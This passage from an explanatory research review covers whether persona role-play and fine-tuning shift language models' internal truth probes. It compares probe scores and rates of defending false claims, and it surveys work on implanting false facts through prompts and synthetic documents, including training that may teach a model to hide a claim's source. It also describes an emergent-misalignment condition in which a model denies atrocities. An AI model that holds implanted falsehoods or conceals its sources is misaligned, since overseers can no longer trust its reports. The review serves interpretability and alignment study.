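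| Statements | System prompt | 32 examples | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any period | −2.38 | −3.26 | −2.55 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.14 | −2.11 |
| Falsehoods the persona would reject | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| Falsehoods the persona would believe | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |

Every score fell, but the scores for the persona's own errors fell least. Suppose the statements about the ether and the Sun's orbit both start at −1, which is close to the study's averages for the two kinds of falsehood. With the system prompt, the ether statement falls to −1.91 and the Sun's orbit statement to −2.88. The gap between them is now 0.97, although neither has moved towards "true".

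The two sets of figures also appear to use different units. The protection gaps are in raw probe units, while the lifts are fractions of the distance between a typical falsehood and a typical truth. For Qwen, the study reports the gap from 32 examples in both units, as 1.18 in raw units and 0.033 as a fraction of that distance. Qwen's gap with a system prompt was also 0.033. In both cases, playing the persona separated the two kinds of falsehood by about a thirtieth of the distance from false to true.

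In the table, the scores of simple facts also fell further than those of obvious falsehoods, which makes little sense if the probe measures only truth. The researchers had trained the probe on plain text, and when they checked it on chat-formatted text, it could no longer tell true statements from false ones at layers 24 to 30 of Llama. It still worked well at layer 56, where the persona's errors also stayed close to the other falsehoods. The layer 30 figures can therefore illustrate how a gap can arise without a lift, but their exact sizes are unreliable.

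### How firm the larger figures are

The 0.124 for character training also comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the figure is 0.201. Both figures are gaps between the two kinds of falsehood, whereas the 0.05 for fine-tuning on answers is a direct increase. The gap for fine-tuning on answers at layer 56 is −0.029, so character training clearly had a larger effect.

The sign of the effect seems reliable, but its size isn't, because it depends on the probe. The original model's probe, used unchanged, gives a gap of only 0.04 at layer 56. Keeping that probe's direction but resetting its 0 and 1 points for the trained model raises the gap to 0.39.

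Unlike the lighter methods, character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's contemporaries would have rejected. In a separate behavioural test, the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The figure of 0.28 for emergent misalignment averages two categories, denial of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Scores for ordinary errors, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, rose by only 0.01. The effect of bad medical advice on claims about the Holocaust is striking, but the personas were tested on different statements, so the comparison with Darwin's ether is rough. The lift also differed between two versions of Llama trained on the same number of medical examples, at 0.28 and 0.44.

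The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers trained Llama on the same number of examples of Ada Lovelace's answers, with the same settings, and the lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44.

### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

In the two behavioural tests, the model faced either a challenge to a false claim it appeared to have made or a question that depended on the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies. These are the results for Llama:

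| Method | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | below 14.2% | shown only on a chart |
| In-context examples | below 14.2% | shown only on a chart |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

The paper gives no exact rates for the first two methods but reports that defence rose steadily from the lightest method to the heaviest. On Qwen, the rates were 17.3 and 26.4 per cent after fine-tuning on answers, and 41.6 and 53.8 per cent after character training.

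When challenged about the ether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently. This retraction also fits the system prompt, which describes Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. A low defence rate might therefore reflect faithful acting as much as a lack of commitment.

Modesty can't explain the whole result, because the same fine-tuned models defended true claims from the persona's period 64.9 per cent of the time. Their rate for falsehoods the persona would have rejected was only 0.5 per cent. The 14.2 per cent is therefore low, but it still reflects the persona's views. A real Darwin would presumably have been surer of natural selection than of the ether, but the study doesn't measure how firmly each figure held each belief.

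The emergent misalignment results are harder to interpret. The misaligned Llama defended false claims more often than true ones (56 per cent against 35), which suggests that it was not simply refusing to back down. But it also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates, even though the probe's scores for them had hardly changed. The researchers describe this as general rigidity. A model can evidently defend a claim without representing it as true, so character training's 62.3 per cent is weaker evidence of belief than it looks.

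Among the models fine-tuned on answers, probe scores agree to some extent with whether the model defends a statement. The models defended statements about 7 per cent of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27 per cent of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation is weak (0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

### Truth or plausibility

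A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may instead learn something that correlates with truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The claim that the ether exists, for example, sounds much more plausible than the claim that the Sun circles the Earth. But without a persona, the probe gave the two kinds of falsehood almost the same average score, so general plausibility can't explain the gap that appeared once the model was given a persona.

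Plausibility in context could still explain the gap. A page of Victorian biography makes a sentence about the ether a more likely continuation, whether or not the model represents it as true. On Llama, the gap was 0.88 with each persona's own facts, 0.67 with facts about the other figures, and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts unrelated to any persona. Much of Llama's gap therefore came from reading biography or facts of any kind. On Qwen, only the persona's own facts produced a gap.

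The researchers trained a second probe to predict whether the persona would accept a falsehood. It was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction in the model's activity was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. This is some of their best evidence that the truth probe was not only detecting what Darwin would say, because the model represents that separately.

### Role-play that does move the probe

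Other experiments have found much larger changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B and used a probe to compare true and false answers to yes-or-no questions. They trained the probe partly on examples in which the model was told to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the probe would not simply detect the expected answer.

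In one script, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it talked about chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about the subject of the conversation as more factual than true ones. Its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories changed the readings much less.

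Lampinen and colleagues also conclude that this is role-play and not a change in what the model knows, but from nearly the opposite evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues call role-play shallow because the probe reading hardly moved, whereas in Lampinen and colleagues' study it moved so easily that "belief" seems the wrong word. Together, the studies suggest that the size of the change in a probe reading can't by itself show whether a model is acting or its view of the world has changed.

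The difference may come from the text in the models' context. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a biography or an instruction, and their probe tests contained no earlier discussion of the ether. The scripted conversations showed the model already making the false claims for several turns. The probe might give a different reading if a model playing Darwin had defended the ether for ten turns, but neither study tests this.

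Model size may also matter, since the readings changed less in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version, the smallest tested. Sturgeon and colleagues' persona results come from two models, one of them small and neither close to the most capable current models. Their conclusion may not hold for larger models or longer conversations.

A probe built on the default assistant may also work less well when the model plays Darwin. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona. Even if truth scores change little, role-play may have other effects on the model. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) found that role-play shifted models' internal representation of time and made their knowledge of the world less consistent.

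### Facts implanted on purpose

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted their behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). Slocum's team tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept false facts without giving it a persona, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used either the most convincing of 20 system prompts or fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that presented the false fact as common knowledge. They also tried editing the relevant part of the network directly, which worked poorly.

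Both the prompt and the documents led the model to use a false fact in related tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven. When a second model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the document-trained model usually defended it. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

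A standard truth probe classified the prompted facts as true, except for the most absurd ones. The Darwin prompt had only a small effect on the same model, probably because it describes Darwin and his period and leaves the model to work out what he thought about light, while the prompts for these facts argue at length that a particular claim is correct.

A stricter probe, trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, detected most of the false facts, missing only some of the more plausible ones from the document training. The probe had partly learned a feature associated with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts as suppositions.

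*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* criticizes earlier tests of this kind because a model can score well when its system prompt merely states the false fact, and takes this as a sign that the tests don't measure belief. Slocum and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, since prompted facts did well on the easier tests but badly under challenge. Prompted personas also do badly under challenge.

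Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train away that weakness. Before this training, when Qwen 3 8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with a prompt stating the fact each document was about, then tested it on new false facts. The share of simple questions on which it used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent.

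Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the untrained model processed a false fact from its prompt, but rare after the training. When challenged repeatedly, the trained model still gave up its facts more often than a model trained on documents about one particular fact. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which they warn may have taught it to hide the source without accepting the fact more deeply.

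Even training on documents can produce something closer to a role than a general belief. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents that say Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. The model acted as if the claim were true only when the system prompt called it Qwen3.
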